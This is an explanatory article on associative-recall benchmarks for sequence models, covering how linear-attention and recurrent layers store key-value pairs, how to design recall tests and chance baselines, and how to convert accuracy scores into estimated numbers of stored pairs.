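# Measuring how many key-value pairs a sequence model can store, and whether recall extends beyond the number seen in training

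## What it means for a sequence model to store key-value pairs

Sequence models are neural networks that read a list of symbols in order and predict what comes next. Language models are the best-known kind. Associative recall is a small test of how much such a network can carry forward from what it has just read. The model reads a few arbitrary pairs, each a key followed by its value, and then one of the keys again:

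A 4 B 3 C 6 A ?

The right answer is 4. A may be paired with 9 in the next sequence, so the model has to get the answer from the sequence itself. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) introduced multi-query associative recall, the version of the task now in common use, in which the model has to recall the values for many of the keys in one sequence.

Researchers use this test to answer two questions. The first is how far the load n (the number of pairs in one sequence) can rise before the model starts to answer wrongly. The second is whether recall holds at list lengths the model didn't see in training. Results on a related task show why the second question matters. In *Repeat After Me*, Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024) trained several models to copy strings of up to 50 tokens until all of them did it perfectly, then tested them on strings of up to 1,000. The recurrent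 models' scores dropped to zero almost as soon as the strings exceeded the training length, while the transformers' scores declined much more gradually. Such a collapse could mean that the model's memory was full or that it had learned a procedure that works only at the lengths used in training, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Tokens, vectors and the state

A token is the unit a model reads, such as a word, a piece of a word or, in the example, a single letter or digit. The model replaces each token with a vector, a list of numbers fixed in training. A layer then computes three more vectors from it, called the key, value and query vectors (k, v and q). The test also uses the words "key" and "value", but with different meanings. Its key A is a token. The layer uses the key vector k to store information under A, and the query vector q to look up A when it appears again.

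The state is everything the model carries forward from the tokens it has already read. In a standard transformer, which uses softmax attention, the state is a growing archive of every past key vector and value vector. To answer a query, the layer takes the dot product of q with each stored k, turns the results into weights with an exponential, and returns the weighted average of the values:

o_t = Σ_i w_i v_i, where w_i = exp(q_t · k_i) / Σ_j exp(q_t · k_j)

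Softmax attention stores every past key-value pair, so its memory use grows with the text, and each new token has to be compared with all the stored pairs. *Transformers are RNNs* (Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues, 2020) removed this growth with linear attention, which replaces the exponential with a product that can be summed in advance. All the past pairs are then combined into one matrix, so each step takes the same memory and computation however long the text is. DeltaNet, gated DeltaNet and Mamba are later designs that also keep a fixed-size state and differ mainly in how they update it.

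A fixed-size state saves a lot of memory. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) trained language models in which one layer carries forward 131,072 numbers (eight matrices of 128 by 128), however many tokens it has read. A softmax layer of the same width adds 2,048 numbers per token, so its cache outgrows the fixed state after 64 tokens and is 64 times larger at the 4,096 tokens of their training context. Researchers run recall tests to find out what the smaller state loses in exchange.

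### Writing to a matrix and reading from it

Linear attention, in its simplest form, writes a pair by adding the outer product of its key and value vectors to the matrix, and reads by multiplying the matrix with the query:

S_t = S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T (write)

o_t = S_t^T q_t (read)

S_t is the matrix after token t, and S without a subscript is the state size, the number of entries in that matrix. The outer product k v^T is a matrix in which each row is a copy of v scaled by one entry of k.

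In a two-dimensional example, the values 4 and 3 have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the keys A and B also have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). Storing A→4 puts (1, 0) in the first row of the matrix, and storing B→3 puts (0, 1) in the second. The key vectors are orthogonal, meaning their dot product is zero, so each value can be retrieved without interference from the other pair. A query for A, q = (1, 0), returns the first row, (1, 0), which is the vector for 4.

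Now tilt the key vector of B to (0.6, 0.8), so that it overlaps with A by 0.6. Writing B→3 adds (0, 0.6) to the first row and (0, 0.8) to the second. The query for A now returns (1, 0.6), which is the value 4 plus six tenths of the value 3. The extra 0.6 is interference, the error that other stored pairs add when the layer reads one of them. Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory*, write the read as a sum of a signal and a noise term:

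S_t^T k_i = v_i (k_i · k_i) + Σ_(j≠i) v_j (k_j · k_i)

The noise vanishes only if the key being read is orthogonal to all the others. A space of d dimensions can hold at most d mutually orthogonal vectors. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) point out in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* that storing more than d pairs must therefore produce some retrieval error.

An error in the retrieved vector does not always produce a wrong answer, though. The model compares the retrieved vector with the vector of every possible value and outputs the best match. For (1, 0.6), the dot product with 4 is 1 and with 3 is 0.6, so the answer is still 4. Adding a third pair, C→6, makes the answer wrong if C has the key vector (0.8, 0.6) and 6 has the value vector (−0.6, 0.8). The query for A then returns (0.52, 1.24). The scores are now 0.52 for 4, 1.24 for 3 and 0.68 for 6, so the model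 answers 3.

Real layers have far more room than this. Two random unit vectors in 128 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.09, not 0.6, and the overlaps can be positive or negative, so they partly cancel. But noise still builds up with each added pair until it starts to make answers wrong. *Triadic Linear Attention* (2026) contrasts this gradual decline with memory systems that evict whole entries when they run out of space.

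Softmax attention has another advantage besides its growing archive, as the same three pairs show. Suppose the layer multiplies its query by ten. In linear attention every score grows tenfold and the layer still gives the wrong answer. In softmax attention the exponential increases the differences between the weights, giving roughly 0.87 to A's value, 0.02 to B's and 0.12 to C's, and the layer returns (0.80, 0.11), which is clearly closest to 4. The overlaps between the keys have not changed, but softmax attention can suppress their effect because it still has each key separately.

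The equations also omit the step that combines a key with its value. A and 4 are separate tokens, but one write needs a key vector made from A and a value vector made from 4. Many fixed-state models combine them with a short convolution, a small filter that mixes each token's vector with those of the few tokens before it. *On the Recall Scaling Laws in Mamba* (Koren, Ben-Kish and colleagues, 2026) describes a circuit in which the convolution places the previous token's vector beside the current one, and the layer then stores the current token with the previous one as its key. In its simplest form, the circuit also stores B with 4 as its key, since B follows 4 in the list, and that useless pair adds noise too.

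A transformer usually uses a whole layer to form the pairs. *Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) found that one layer of softmax attention fails the recall test, but that two layers pass, as does one layer with a convolution added. So a model can fail this test because it never formed the pairs, even if its state had enough room for them.

### Overwriting and forgetting

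Plain linear attention only adds. If A turns up a second time with a new value, the matrix holds the sum of the old value and the new one. Schlag and colleagues proposed the delta rule as a remedy. Before writing, the layer reads what the matrix currently returns for the key, and then writes only the difference:

S_t = S_(t-1) + β_t k_t (v_t − S_(t-1)^T k_t)^T

The layer computes the write strength β_t, which lies between 0 and 1, from the current token. When β_t = 1 and the key vector has length one, the new value completely replaces the old one. DeltaNet uses this update.

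In a recall test where no key repeats, the delta rule has no old values to replace, but it still matters because it corrects for overlap between keys. With the tilted keys and β = 1, writing A→4 makes the matrix return (0.6, 0) for B before B has been written. When B→3 is written, the rule subtracts this leak, and B reads back as exactly (0, 1). The correction also changes A, which now reads back as (0.64, 0.6) instead of the (1, 0.6) that plain addition gave. After C→6 is written, C reads back perfectly and both older pairs come out wrong. No update rule can make a third orthogonal direction in two dimensions, but the delta rule favours recent pairs over older ones. Lindqvist and Orvieto saw the same preference in trained models on a copying task. The delta-rule variants copied the last 16 tokens 1.41 times as accurately as the first 16, whereas plain linear attention did slightly better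 on the early ones.

A forget gate shrinks the whole matrix a little before each write:

S_t = α_t S_(t-1) + k_t v_t^T

The factor α_t also lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the current token. Mamba-2 uses one such factor for a whole matrix, while the original Mamba uses a separate factor for each entry. The gate is useful in running text, where much of what came earlier stops mattering. In a recall test, every pair may still come up, so forgetting mostly hurts recall. Even a factor of 0.99 leaves only 37% of a pair's original strength after 100 tokens. To do well, a gated model has to learn to keep α_t very near 1 while it reads the list.

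In *Gated Delta Networks*, Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024) combined gating with the delta rule in gated DeltaNet. They reasoned that a gate clears memory quickly but indiscriminately, while the delta rule edits one association at a time, so it cannot clear much at once.

The table gives the result of the query for A in each of the cases, with α = 0.5 for the gate.

| Update | Keys | Pairs stored | Read for A | Answer |
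|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Orthogonal | 2 | (1, 0) | 4 |
| Plain addition | Overlapping | 2 | (1, 0.6) | 4 |
| Delta rule | Overlapping | 2 | (0.64, 0.6) | 4 |
| Forget gate | Overlapping | 2 | (0.5, 0.6) | 3 |
| Plain addition | Overlapping | 3 | (0.52, 1.24) | 3 |
| Softmax attention, query scaled by ten | Overlapping | 3 | (0.80, 0.11) | 4 |

### The state is not the weights

A language model also stores facts that are not in its input, such as the capital of France. These facts are in its weights, the numbers that are set during training and fixed afterward. Schlag and colleagues use the older term "slow weights" for weights that change only in training, and "fast weights" for those the network rewrites as it processes a sequence. The matrix S_t is a set of fast weights that starts empty with each new sequence.

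Other research measures the slow kind of storage, in the weights. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of transformers and estimated that models in the GPT family can memorise about 3.6 bits per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports a range of 2 to 4 bits per parameter across earlier work. These figures don't measure how many pairs a state can hold. The recall test draws new pairs for every sequence, so the model can't memorise them in its weights during training and can only learn the procedure for storing and looking them up.

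Measurements also show this separation. Lindqvist and Orvieto varied the parameter count of small linear-attention models from 0.27 million to 4.4 million while holding the state size fixed. The number of pairs recalled changed little in most configurations, and varied with the state size instead.

### Three things people call capacity

Claims about how much a model "can store" often conflate three different quantities. The three differ widely for a state of 1,024 numbers, a common size in small experiments.

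The loosest limit is the storage limit, which is how much a state of a given size could hold in principle. A state of 1,024 numbers at 32 bits each has 32,768 bits. Picking one value out of 4,096 takes 12 bits, so the state has room for about 2,700 values, before any allowance for recording which key each belongs to. No choice of weights can exceed this limit. Jelassi and colleagues calculate similarly that 1,000 such numbers could hold at least 2,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000. They add that a model with enough room may still not learn to use it.

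The next quantity is the number of pairs the architecture could store with the best possible weights. A linear-attention layer has to write with outer products and read with a matrix product, which restricts how it can encode information. If the 1,024 numbers form a single 32-by-32 matrix, the layer can recall at most 32 pairs without error, because there are only 32 orthogonal keys. It can store more if some noise is acceptable, as the worked example suggests it often is. One way to study this capacity is to set the weights by hand instead of training them. Koren and colleagues did this for a simplified Mamba layer and proved that it recalls perfectly when it has one dimension for every token in the vocabulary, and with high probability when it has far fewer.

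The last is what a trained model recalls. It is the only one of the three that a test score measures directly, and it can be well below the other two. Boesch and Wee (2026), in *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences*, trained a gated DeltaNet layer with a state of exactly 1,024 numbers on lists of 32 pairs, and it answered 51.8% of queries correctly. A better learning rate raised this to 87.0% with no change to the state or the architecture, so the first score greatly understated the state's capacity. At the original learning rate, adding a short convolution, which takes up no room in the state, raised accuracy to 98.3%.

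"Capacity" on its own is best used for the number of pairs a trained model recalls at a stated accuracy. This number is a lower bound on what the architecture could store, because a model that fails on a longer list may have too small a state or may not have been trained well enough. In *Constant-Memory Recall*, Larson (2026) reports that a small DeltaNet variant reached 99.95% accuracy on 32 pairs, when choosing among the values in the sequence, but near-chance accuracy on 48 pairs after a quarter of the training budget. Larson writes that the failed run "does not locate a capacity limit".

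## Building a retrieval test that measures storage

A recall score measures storage only if the model has to keep every pair in its state and longer lists are harder solely because they contain more pairs. Some test designs let a model score points without storing any pairing, while others make it fail when most of its state is unused. Whether a test avoids both problems depends on six choices about its sequences.

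### One question or many

Before 2023, recall tests usually had one question per sequence. Arora and colleagues give this example:

A 4 B 3 C 6 E 2 F 1 C 6 G 8 → B ?

The answer is 3. The question always came at the same position, and the vocabulary had at most 40 tokens. Gated convolutions, a family of models that mix tokens through filters fixed in training, solved this test perfectly at most lengths but were clearly worse than transformers at recalling repeated phrases in real text. Arora and colleagues attributed the mismatch to the test, because real text requires a model to make several lookups in one pass, at varying distances, with a vocabulary much larger than the dimension of its vectors.

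Multi-query associative recall (MQAR) adds these conditions. The input is a sequence of tokens x_0, …, x_(N−1). At each position i, the model has to check whether the same token occurred at an earlier position j and, if so, output the token that followed it, x_(j+1). In this example the answers are 4, 6, 1, 2 and 3:

A 4 B 3 C 6 F 1 E 2 → A ? C ? F ? E ? B ?

To generate the sequences, Arora and colleagues split a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens into 4,096 keys and 4,096 values. They give each key a random value, select n of the pairs and place them in the first 2n positions. Each selected pair recurs once, at a distance drawn from a power law, because the distances between repeated phrases in real text also follow a power law. Most of those phrases recur within 100 tokens, and a few recur much later. In one experiment they fixed the sequence length at 256 tokens and raised n from 8 to 64. In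 another they raised the length from 64 to 512 tokens, which increases the number of different distances.

Asking more questions does not increase how much a model has to store. Even a single question could be about any key, so the model has to keep all the pairs. Extra questions make it handle more distances at once and provide more answers per sequence for training and scoring.

This reasoning assumes that the model sees the list before the questions. *When Less Memory Helps* (2026) describes a test that deliberately breaks this assumption. Each sequence starts with ten slots, some of which contain a key that may be asked about later, followed by the list and then ten questions. A model can do well on the keys shown in advance by storing only those, so its score on them measures selection as well as storage.

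Asking many questions also creates a shortcut. If every key comes up exactly once and the model sees the right answer after each question, it can rule out the values already used. *Direct access attention* (Dennis, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts the accuracy from elimination alone at 34% for eight pairs, which is the average of 1/8, 1/7 and so on up to 1. The same average is 13% for 32 pairs, so the shortcut inflates scores most on short lists. Dennis and colleagues remove it by drawing the questions with replacement. They also hide the answers, since a model could otherwise answer a repeated question by copying the answer shown earlier. If each key comes up only once, hiding the answers is enough to prevent both elimination and copying.

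### Unique or repeated keys

In *Associative Recurrent Memory Transformer*, Rodkin, Kuratov and colleagues (2024) built two tests that differ mainly in this choice. Their model is a transformer that reads its input in segments and carries a delta-rule memory from one segment to the next.

In the Remember task, the model reads a list of key-value pairs, then one of the keys, and has to produce that key's value. Every key in the list is different. Each key is three integers from 0 to 15, so there are 16³ = 4,096 possible keys. The values are also made of integers from 0 to 15. Models that work in segments get one pair per segment, so a list of 200 pairs takes 200 segments and the answer comes in the 201st.

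In the Rewrite task, keys repeat, and the correct answer is the latest value given for the key. Each key is a single integer, so only 16 keys exist. Rodkin and colleagues train on up to 50 pairs and test on up to 500.

In Remember, a list of 200 pairs requires the model to store all 200. In Rewrite, the model never needs to store more than 16, because each new value for a key replaces the old one. If all keys are equally likely, a list of 50 pairs already includes about 15 of the 16 keys, so going from 50 pairs to 500 adds almost nothing to store but requires ten times as many updates. Rewrite therefore measures whether a model can keep replacing old values cleanly, and a good score at 500 pairs is not evidence that the model can store 500.

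Repeated keys also require a rule for which value is correct, and models differ in the rule they follow by default. Brösamle (2026), in *Latest Exact Match Attention*, trained three kinds of model on lists without repeats, then tested them with 64 keys that each appeared four times with different values. His mechanism, which looks up the most recent exact match, put 99.6% of its probability on the newest value. Softmax attention put 53% there and gated DeltaNet 23%, with much of the rest on older values. Boesch and Wee use the opposite rule in one of their tests, where later pairs reuse the keys as decoys and the first value remains correct. A low score on either kind of test could mean that the model lost the value or that it followed the wrong rule, an ambiguity that unique keys avoid.

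### How many keys and values exist

If the key vocabulary is small, a fixed-state model can avoid interference entirely. With 16 possible keys and key vectors of 16 or more dimensions, training can give each key its own orthogonal direction, so the state works like a table with one slot per key. With 4,096 keys and 64 dimensions, most keys have to overlap with others, and interference then depends on which keys appear together. The vocabulary also limits the length of the test. If keys can't repeat within a list, the list can't contain more pairs than there are keys.

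The value vocabulary v sets how much information each pair carries. Picking one of 16 values takes 4 bits, and picking one of 4,096 takes 12. It also sets how many wrong candidates the model has to tell apart from the right one when it compares them with the retrieved vector. The effect on measured capacity is modest. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that plain linear attention recalled about one pair for every 32 numbers in its state with a total vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, and one for every 36 with 32,768. Two capacity figures are therefore comparable only if the vocabularies match.

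Keys and values can come from separate sets or a shared one. Dennis and colleagues draw both from one pool of 512 tokens, and Larson links the tokens of each sequence in a cycle, so that every token is the key for the next. A shared set makes the test harder for reasons that have little to do with storage. In the list A B C D, with the pairs A→B and C→D, B and C also look like a pair if B can be a key. A stray B→C entry could then give a real key a second, wrong value, whereas with separate sets it only adds noise.

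### Keys made of several tokens

Multi-token keys give a large key space from a small vocabulary, which is how Remember gets 4,096 keys from 16 integers. But the model has to combine each key's tokens into one vector before it can store anything. Keys such as 3-0-12 and 3-0-7 share most of their tokens, so a model that combines tokens poorly will confuse the two keys even if its state has room for both.

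Rochau (2026), in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models*, deliberately includes this difficulty. His test uses keys and values of varying length, and the keys share beginnings and inner parts. One key can be the start of a longer one, so the model has to work out whether the key is complete before it answers. As in Brösamle's test, the answers never enter the input. These keys are closer to names and phrases in real text, but the score now combines the abilities to recognise where a key ends, build a vector for it and store the pair. Single-token keys remove the need for the first ability and make the second much easier.

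Multi-token values also cause a scoring problem that single-token values avoid. If the model sees the first token of the right value before predicting the second, the first token can reveal the rest.

### Filler between the pairs and the questions

Filler tokens lengthen a sequence without adding pairs. They test whether the model can keep irrelevant tokens out of its memory and retain the pairs until it is queried. These abilities are useful, but they are separate from how many pairs the model can store.

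Boesch and Wee showed that a model can fail a retrieval test even when its state has room for the pairs. They put four pairs at the start of a sequence, followed by distractor tokens and one question at the end. A gated DeltaNet layer with a short convolution had recalled 98.3% of 32 pairs without distractors, but a two-layer model built from the same layer scored about 1.8% on the four pairs, which is chance. The same architecture later scored 100% with a different training schedule, so its state had room for all four pairs.

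Filler can also take up storage, because plain linear attention writes something for every token it reads, whether or not the token belongs to a pair. Dennis and colleagues insert 64 distractors from the same vocabulary as the pairs, so the model can't recognise them by identity. They estimate that their linear-attention layer can keep about 264 associations apart, which they compare with the total number of tokens, not the number of pairs. Accuracy was 100% with 64 pairs (208 tokens) and began to fall with 128 pairs (336 tokens), where it was 99.3%.

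Brösamle leaves filler out. He notes that several earlier versions of the test use at most 64 or 256 pairs and get their length from filler, and he chose larger lists because this "actually requires a larger state to solve". His sequence consists of n pairs, a separator token, and then all n keys in random order. With three pairs and a vertical bar as the separator, it looks like this:

A 4 B 3 C 6 | C A B

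The model has to output 6, 4 and 3 as it reads the last three tokens. The keys come from a vocabulary of 4,096 and don't repeat, while the values come from a separate vocabulary of 4,096 and can repeat. A sequence with n pairs has 3n + 1 tokens. When the model reaches the separator, it has to hold all n pairs, because it will be queried on every key. Brösamle tests lists of 4 to 4,096 pairs, and the largest uses every key in the vocabulary.

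### Whether the load grows with the sequence length

Doubling the number of pairs roughly doubles the sequence length in Brösamle's layout. The same is true in Lindqvist and Orvieto's main experiments, where the sequence has six tokens for every pair. This makes little difference if the model trains at each size. But if a model trained on short lists fails on longer ones, the cause could be the extra pairs or the extra length.

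Fixing the sequence length, as Arora and colleagues do at 256 tokens, does not quite isolate the load either. As n goes from 8 to 64, the list grows from 16 positions to 128 and the stretch after it shrinks from 240 to 128, so higher loads come with shorter average distances.

The best way to separate the effect of more pairs from the effect of a longer sequence is to do a second run that keeps the number of pairs at the trained size and pads the sequence with filler to the length of the larger list. If the model recalls the padded list but fails on the larger one, length alone can't explain the failure. If it also fails on the padded list, the result is ambiguous, because filler can itself impair recall.

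The table compares the designs.

| Test | Possible keys | Questions per sequence | Filler | Length with n pairs | Most pairs to hold at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MQAR, Arora and colleagues | 4,096 | n | Yes | Fixed, e.g. 256 tokens | 64 at length 256 |
| Remember, Rodkin and colleagues | 4,096 (three tokens each) | 1 | No | n + 1 segments | 200 in training |
| Rewrite, Rodkin and colleagues | 16 | 1 | No | n + 1 segments | 16 |
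| Dennis and colleagues | 512, shared with values | 8 | 64 tokens | 2n + 81 tokens | 512 |
| Brösamle | 4,096 | n | No | 3n + 1 tokens | 4,096 |

### What a model can score by guessing

The simplest baseline is a random guess among all v values, which is right with probability 1/v. That is 3.8% for the 26 values in Boesch and Wee's main test and 0.02% for 4,096 values.

A model can do better if it remembers which values appeared but not which keys they belonged to. If it picks one of the n listed values at random, it is right with probability

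1/n + (1 − 1/n)/v

The first term is the chance of picking the right pair, and the second is the chance of picking a different pair with the same value. With 32 pairs and 26 values, they add up to 6.8%, the figure Boesch and Wee report. With 32 pairs and 4,096 values, they add up to 3.1%, about 130 times the rate from guessing among all the values. A score of 3% on that second test is therefore not evidence of recall.

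A list of 32 pairs with only 26 possible values must contain repeats, and the most common value appears almost four times on average. A model that always answered with that value would be right about 12% of the time, without using the pairings. This is higher than the 6.8% that Boesch and Wee give as the best score for a strategy that ignores the pairings. In their experiments, a Mamba-2 layer without its convolution scored 15.1% on 32 pairs, only slightly above 12%. With thousands of possible values, repeats are rare, and answering with the most common value gains almost nothing.

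Some researchers restrict the answer to values that occur in the sequence. Larson uses 32 candidates, so chance is 1/32, or 3.1%, and sets a threshold in advance of three times chance as the minimum evidence of recall. The restriction gives higher scores than a choice from the full vocabulary because the model can't output a token that wasn't in the sequence. Chance also changes with the load, from 25% at 4 pairs to 3.1% at 32, so raw scores at different loads are hard to compare. The next section derives a formula that corrects for guessing, which needs a different chance level in each case.

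Testing a deliberately weak model can show whether there are unforeseen ways to answer without storing the pairs. Dennis and colleagues ran softmax attention that could see only the last eight tokens, while every answer lay at least 66 tokens back. Its accuracy stayed at chance for every list size, so the tokens around the question did not reveal the answers.

### The rebinding control

Chance levels cover only the strategies that someone thought to include in the calculation. Boesch and Wee's rebinding control detects any strategy that ignores the pairings. They take a trained model and a test sequence, reassign the values so that each key gets one from a different pair, and score the model against the original answers.

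Suppose the list is A 4 B 3 C 6, and rebinding might change it to A 3 B 6 C 4. A model that reads the pairs now answers 3 for A, which is marked wrong because the original answer was 4, so its score should fall to about chance. A model that answers 4 because 4 is common, or because it favours some values over others, will often answer 4 again and keep its score.

In Boesch and Wee's experiments, rebinding lowered a DeltaNet layer's score on 16 pairs from 100% to 2.4%, so its answers came from the pairs. A single layer of softmax attention scored between 11% and 17%, several times the 3.8% for a random value, but rebinding left its score unchanged, so it had not used the pairings. This fits the earlier finding that one layer of softmax attention cannot form the pairs. Without the rebinding control, its score could have been mistaken for weak recall.

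Scoring the rebound sequences against the new answers also helps. A model that recalls pairs should do as well on these sequences as on the originals, since the new list is also random. Together, the two scores show whether the model's answers changed when the pairs did.

### A specification for one test

The settings below are for a fixed-state model that carries 4,096 numbers, such as a single 64-by-64 matrix. At one pair per 32 numbers, it should recall about 128 pairs, so the loads range from far below to well above that number. The layout and the number of scored answers, 32,768, come from Brösamle. If the answers were independent, the standard error would be at most 0.3 percentage points. Answers from the same list are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger, especially at high loads, where the same number of answers comes from fewer lists.

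| Setting | Choice |
|---|---|
| Keys | 4,096 single tokens, no repeats within a sequence |
| Values | 4,096 other single tokens, drawn uniformly, repeats allowed |
| Layout | n pairs, a separator, all n keys in random order; 3n + 1 tokens; no answers in the input |
| Loads | 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512 pairs |
| Test data | New random sequences, 32,768 answers at each load (2,048 sequences at 16 pairs, 64 at 512) |
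| Scoring | Exact match, with the whole vocabulary as candidates |
| Chance among all values | 0.02% at every load |
| Chance among the values present | 6.3% at 16 pairs, 0.8% at 128, 0.2% at 512 |
| Rebinding control | Same keys and values, every key given another pair's value; the score should fall to chance on the original answers and hold steady on the new ones |
| Length control, for a model trained on up to 128 pairs | 128 pairs plus 384 filler tokens before the separator, which matches the 769 tokens of a 256-pair sequence |
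| Reference model | A two-layer softmax transformer, which should recall nearly every pair; if it fails, fix the training or the test before judging the fixed-state model |

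## Turning an accuracy score into a number of stored pairs

A model that scores 70% on lists of 200 pairs gives the right value for 140 keys in every 200. It has probably stored fewer than 140 pairs, because some of the right answers were lucky guesses. Converting the score into a count means subtracting those guesses, which requires an assumption about what the model does when it has not stored a pair.

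### Correcting for guesses

Rodkin and colleagues make the simplest assumption, that storage is all or nothing. The model has stored k of the n pairs perfectly and always answers correctly when the query is about one of them. For any other key, it picks one of the v possible values at random. A random query is about a stored pair with probability k/n, so the expected accuracy is

a = k/n + (1 − k/n)/v

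Multiplying both sides by nv gives nva = kv + n − k, and solving for k gives

k = n(va − 1)/(v − 1)

With n = 200, v = 16 and a = 0.70, k = 200 × (16 × 0.70 − 1)/(16 − 1) = 136. The model guessed on the other 64 pairs and got one in 16 of them right, which accounts for the remaining 4 correct answers.

In general, the raw count na exceeds k by (n − k)/v. With thousands of possible values, the difference is less than one pair in most tests, and researchers often skip the correction. For example, Lindqvist and Orvieto report that a DeltaNet layer with 84.0% accuracy on 4,096 pairs retrieved 3,442 of them, which is the accuracy times the number of pairs.

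When there are few possible values, the correction matters, and so does using the right v, which is the number of possible complete values, not the number of distinct tokens they are made from. Rodkin and colleagues build values from the integers 0 to 15, so v is 16 if a value is one integer and 256 if it is two. With 200 pairs, using 256 instead of 16 raises the count only from 136 to 140 at 70% accuracy, but from 8 to 19 at 10% accuracy.

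Psychologists apply the same correction to human memory. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, gives it for any guessing rate g:

k = n(a − g)/(1 − g)

Setting g = 1/v gives the formula above. Naim, Katkov and colleagues (2019), in *Fundamental Law of Memory Recall*, showed people lists of 8 to 512 words, then asked which of two words had been on the list. A guess is right half the time, so g = 1/2 and the formula becomes k = n(2a − 1). If people choose correctly 75% of the time after lists of 200 words, they remember about 100 words on average.

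The guessing rate is harder to know when people answer yes or no, because some say yes more readily than others. In *Large-scale study of human memory for meaningful narratives* (2023), participants judged whether clauses came from a story they had just read. The test included lures, clauses that were not in the story, to measure the guessing rate by how often participants wrongly said yes to them.

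A recall test for models has less need of lures. If the values are drawn uniformly and independently, any guess that ignores the sequence is right with probability 1/v, even if the model always guesses the same value. But a guess based on the sequence, such as the most common value in the list, can do better. The rebinding control measures how much better. Let r be the score against the original answers after rebinding. Stored pairs now produce the new value, which matches the original only by coincidence, with probability 1/v. Guesses that ignore the pairings are right as often as before. So

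a = k/n + (1 − k/n)g

r = (k/n)/v + (1 − k/n)g

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes g:

k = n(a − r) × v/(v − 1)

Boesch and Wee tested a recurrent layer with its delta-rule term switched off. It scored 38.2% on 32 pairs with 26 possible values. After rebinding, it scored 7.3%, about twice the 3.8% expected from random values. The standard correction gives 11.4 stored pairs, and the version that uses the measured rebinding score gives 10.3.

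### Sampling error

The accuracy comes from a finite number of queries, so the count has a margin of error. For m independent queries, the standard error of the count is

SE(k) = n × v/(v − 1) × √(a(1 − a)/m)

In the example with 200 pairs, accuracy measured on 1,000 queries has a standard error of 1.45 percentage points, so the count has a standard error of 200 × 16/15 × 0.0145, or about 3 pairs. The 95% interval for the count runs from about 130 to 142 pairs. Halving its width takes four times as many queries.

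The estimate of k can be slightly negative when accuracy is near chance. For example, an accuracy of 6% with 16 values gives k = −0.5. Researchers should keep such results when averaging over runs, since replacing them with zero would bias the average upward.

The formula holds for the Remember task, where each list has one query, so 1,000 queries require 1,000 lists. In MQAR, many queries read the same state. If the key vectors in one list overlap heavily, or a forget gate shrinks the state partway through, many answers from that list will be wrong together. Suppose the 1,000 queries come from 20 lists, with 50 queries per list, and the correlation between answers from the same list is 0.05. The variance is then 1 + 49 × 0.05 = 3.45 times as large, and the standard error rises from about 3 pairs to almost 6.

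The dependence between queries on the same list can also make the estimate more precise. If the model stores exactly 136 pairs from every list of 200, and the test asks for all 200, only the number of correct guesses varies. Five such lists give 1,000 queries and a standard error of only 0.9 pairs.

A bootstrap over lists handles both cases. Naim and colleagues resampled their participants with replacement 500 times, calculated the count for each sample and took the standard deviation of the counts. In a model test, the bootstrap resamples whole lists instead of participants, so the answers from one list stay together.

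Naim and colleagues also gave each participant five trials per list but analysed only the first, because answering one question can disturb memory for the rest. A fixed-state model can have the same problem if it keeps writing to its state while it reads the queries. In their single-layer copying tests, Lindqvist and Orvieto switched off writing, erasing and decay while the model reproduced the sequence. If a test leaves these on, plotting accuracy against query order shows whether later answers are less accurate.

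Using more queries reduces sampling error but not the variation between training runs, which can be far larger. Boesch and Wee trained the same DeltaNet layer 20 times on lists of 32 pairs, and scores ranged from 9.4% to 92.7%, or about 2 to 30 stored pairs. Koren and colleagues report the best of several runs because they want to know whether the architecture can solve the task, rather than how often training succeeds. The best score tends to rise with the number of runs, so it is hard to interpret without that number.

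### When the model holds part of the information

The all-or-nothing assumption fails for a model that remembers only which values were in the list and answers with one of them at random. The chance level given earlier for this strategy, 1/n + (1 − 1/n)/v, is the equation of Rodkin and colleagues with k = 1. The estimate is therefore exactly one pair for any n and v, even though the model has stored all n values and none of the pairings.

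To make this strategy count as zero stored pairs, a researcher can use its accuracy as the guessing rate g. This lowers the count by (n − k)/(n − 1), which is at most one pair if k is at least 1. In the example with 136 stored pairs, the count falls by 0.3.

On the short lists used with people, the choice of guessing rate matters more. Oberauer showed participants two to eight words in a row of frames, then asked which word had been in one of the frames. The options included other words from the list and new words. People made more errors on longer lists, and almost all the additional errors were choices of other words from the same list. They still knew which words they had seen but had forgotten where. Suppose someone answers 80% of questions correctly after eight-word lists, with two list words and two new words to choose from. If guesses are spread over all four options, k is 5.9. If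 people can rule out the new words, a guess is right half the time and k is 4.8.

Oberauer found that the estimates agreed better across different sets of options when he assumed that people guess only among the list words. *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, a reanalysis of his data, points out that the two methods give similar results in most conditions. The large discrepancy comes from the condition with one list word and one new word, where people did very well at every list length.

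His breakdown of errors is also useful for models and is easy to compute. With 128 pairs and 4,096 possible values, a wrong answer chosen at random would come from the list only about 3% of the time. If most wrong answers come from the list, the model is confusing one pair with another, as in the earlier example where interference made it answer 3 instead of 4.

A model can also remember something about every value without remembering any value fully. Suppose it narrows each of 16 possible values to 4 candidates and picks one of them at random. Its accuracy is 25%, and

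k = n(16 × 0.25 − 1)/15 = 0.2n

A model that narrows down every value but stores no pair completely can have an accuracy of 25% on 200 pairs, which gives an estimate of 40 stored pairs. A second model that stores 40 pairs perfectly and guesses on the other 160 has the same accuracy. Accuracy therefore can't distinguish the two models, even though the first holds much more information.

Log-loss can distinguish them because it uses the probability the model gives to the correct value, not just its top answer. The loss on one query is −log₂ of that probability, in bits. With 16 equally likely values, a model that has stored nothing has a loss of 4 bits. The narrowing model gives the correct value a probability of 1/4, so its loss is 2 bits and it has stored 2 bits per pair, or 400 bits over 200 pairs. The other model has a loss of 0 on its 40 stored pairs and 4 bits on the rest, so it has stored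 160 bits. Dividing by 4 bits per value gives the equivalent of 100 complete values for the narrowing model and 40 for the other.

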